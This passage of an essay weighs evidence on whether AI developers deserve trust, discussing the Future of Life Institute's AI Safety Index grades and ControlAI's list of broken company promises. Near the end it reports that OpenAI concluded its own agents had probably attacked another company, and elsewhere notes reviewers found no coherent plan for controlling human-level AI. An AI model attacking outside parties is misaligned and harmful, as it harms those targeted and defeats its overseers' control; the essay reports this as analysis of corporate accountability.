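Polls can't show whether developers deserve distrust, but two campaign groups have tried to assess the companies' conduct directly. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), six outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using evidence from March to June 2025. The five American developers received the following grades.

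| Company | Overall | Current harms | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | A− | D |
| OpenAI | C | B | C− | F |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C+ | D | D− |
| xAI | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | F |

The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed overall, though the institute admits that its standards suit them less well, partly because China already regulates advanced AI. Marks for existential safety were low because the reviewers judged that no company had a coherent plan for controlling the human-level AI it expected to build within a decade. Readers who think such AI is far off can ignore that column, and the other grades look less alarming.

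The index is somewhat useful as a check on public opinion. Its reviewers ranked Anthropic first and Google third, but Americans who have a view of the companies trust Google more than Anthropic, probably because they know Google's other products.

The reviewers aren't wholly detached, however. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that OpenAI later subpoenaed. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, which got the best grade. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades secret, so outsiders can't check whether one reviewer raised or lowered a company's overall grade. Some indicators also reward companies for what they say. The institute praised Anthropic for "proactive risk communication", and companies could earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire. This is a problem if the grades are used to judge whether companies do what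 they say.

Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the index didn't take all of its safety work into account. That may well be true, but a company that wants credit for unpublished work can publish it. The more important limitation is that the evidence is older than Anthropic's policy revision, the break-in and the Accord, so the grades don't measure how well any company has behaved since.

The other group, ControlAI, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its *Artificial Guarantees* compares statements by AI companies and their leaders with what they later said or did. It contrasts OpenAI's claim that being a non-profit let it "stay accountable to humanity as a whole" with Altman's remark to shareholders that the company might become a for-profit corporation. It also contrasts a promise that Anthropic would not advance the most powerful AI with the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet,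 which Anthropic said "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

The Anthropic example is among the strongest, although ControlAI paraphrases the promise instead of quoting it. Anthropic's general answer is that it can't learn to make the most capable models safe without building them. This is a reason for having such models, but it doesn't explain why the company boasted of outperforming its competitors. OpenAI's answer is that its non-profit foundation still controls the business after a 2025 restructuring. Whether that keeps it accountable to humanity depends on how often the foundation overrules the business, which outsiders can't easily find out.

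Other entries are less convincing. ControlAI contrasts Anthropic's support for government testing with its lobbying against a California bill that would have required it. A company can favour regulation and oppose a particular bill without contradicting itself. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote to the governor in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. ControlAI could still make the serious criticism that the amendments weakened enforcement before a disaster, but that would be a disagreement about policy, not proof of a lie. Altman once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us" and later said that AI would change the world less than people think, but he may have changed his mind.

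The events of 2026 are better evidence than either group's assessment, because the companies don't dispute them. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked another company, which is a good reason to doubt that it can control them. Anthropic withdrew its own pledge, so there is also good reason not to rely on voluntary promises that nobody can enforce. Neither event shows that the people in charge lack good will.

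ControlAI's list also leaves out the promises that companies kept. A developer that made a hundred promises and broke five would look the same as one that made five and broke them all. A fairer record would log every public commitment on the day a company makes it, give each one a deadline, and later report which ones the company kept.
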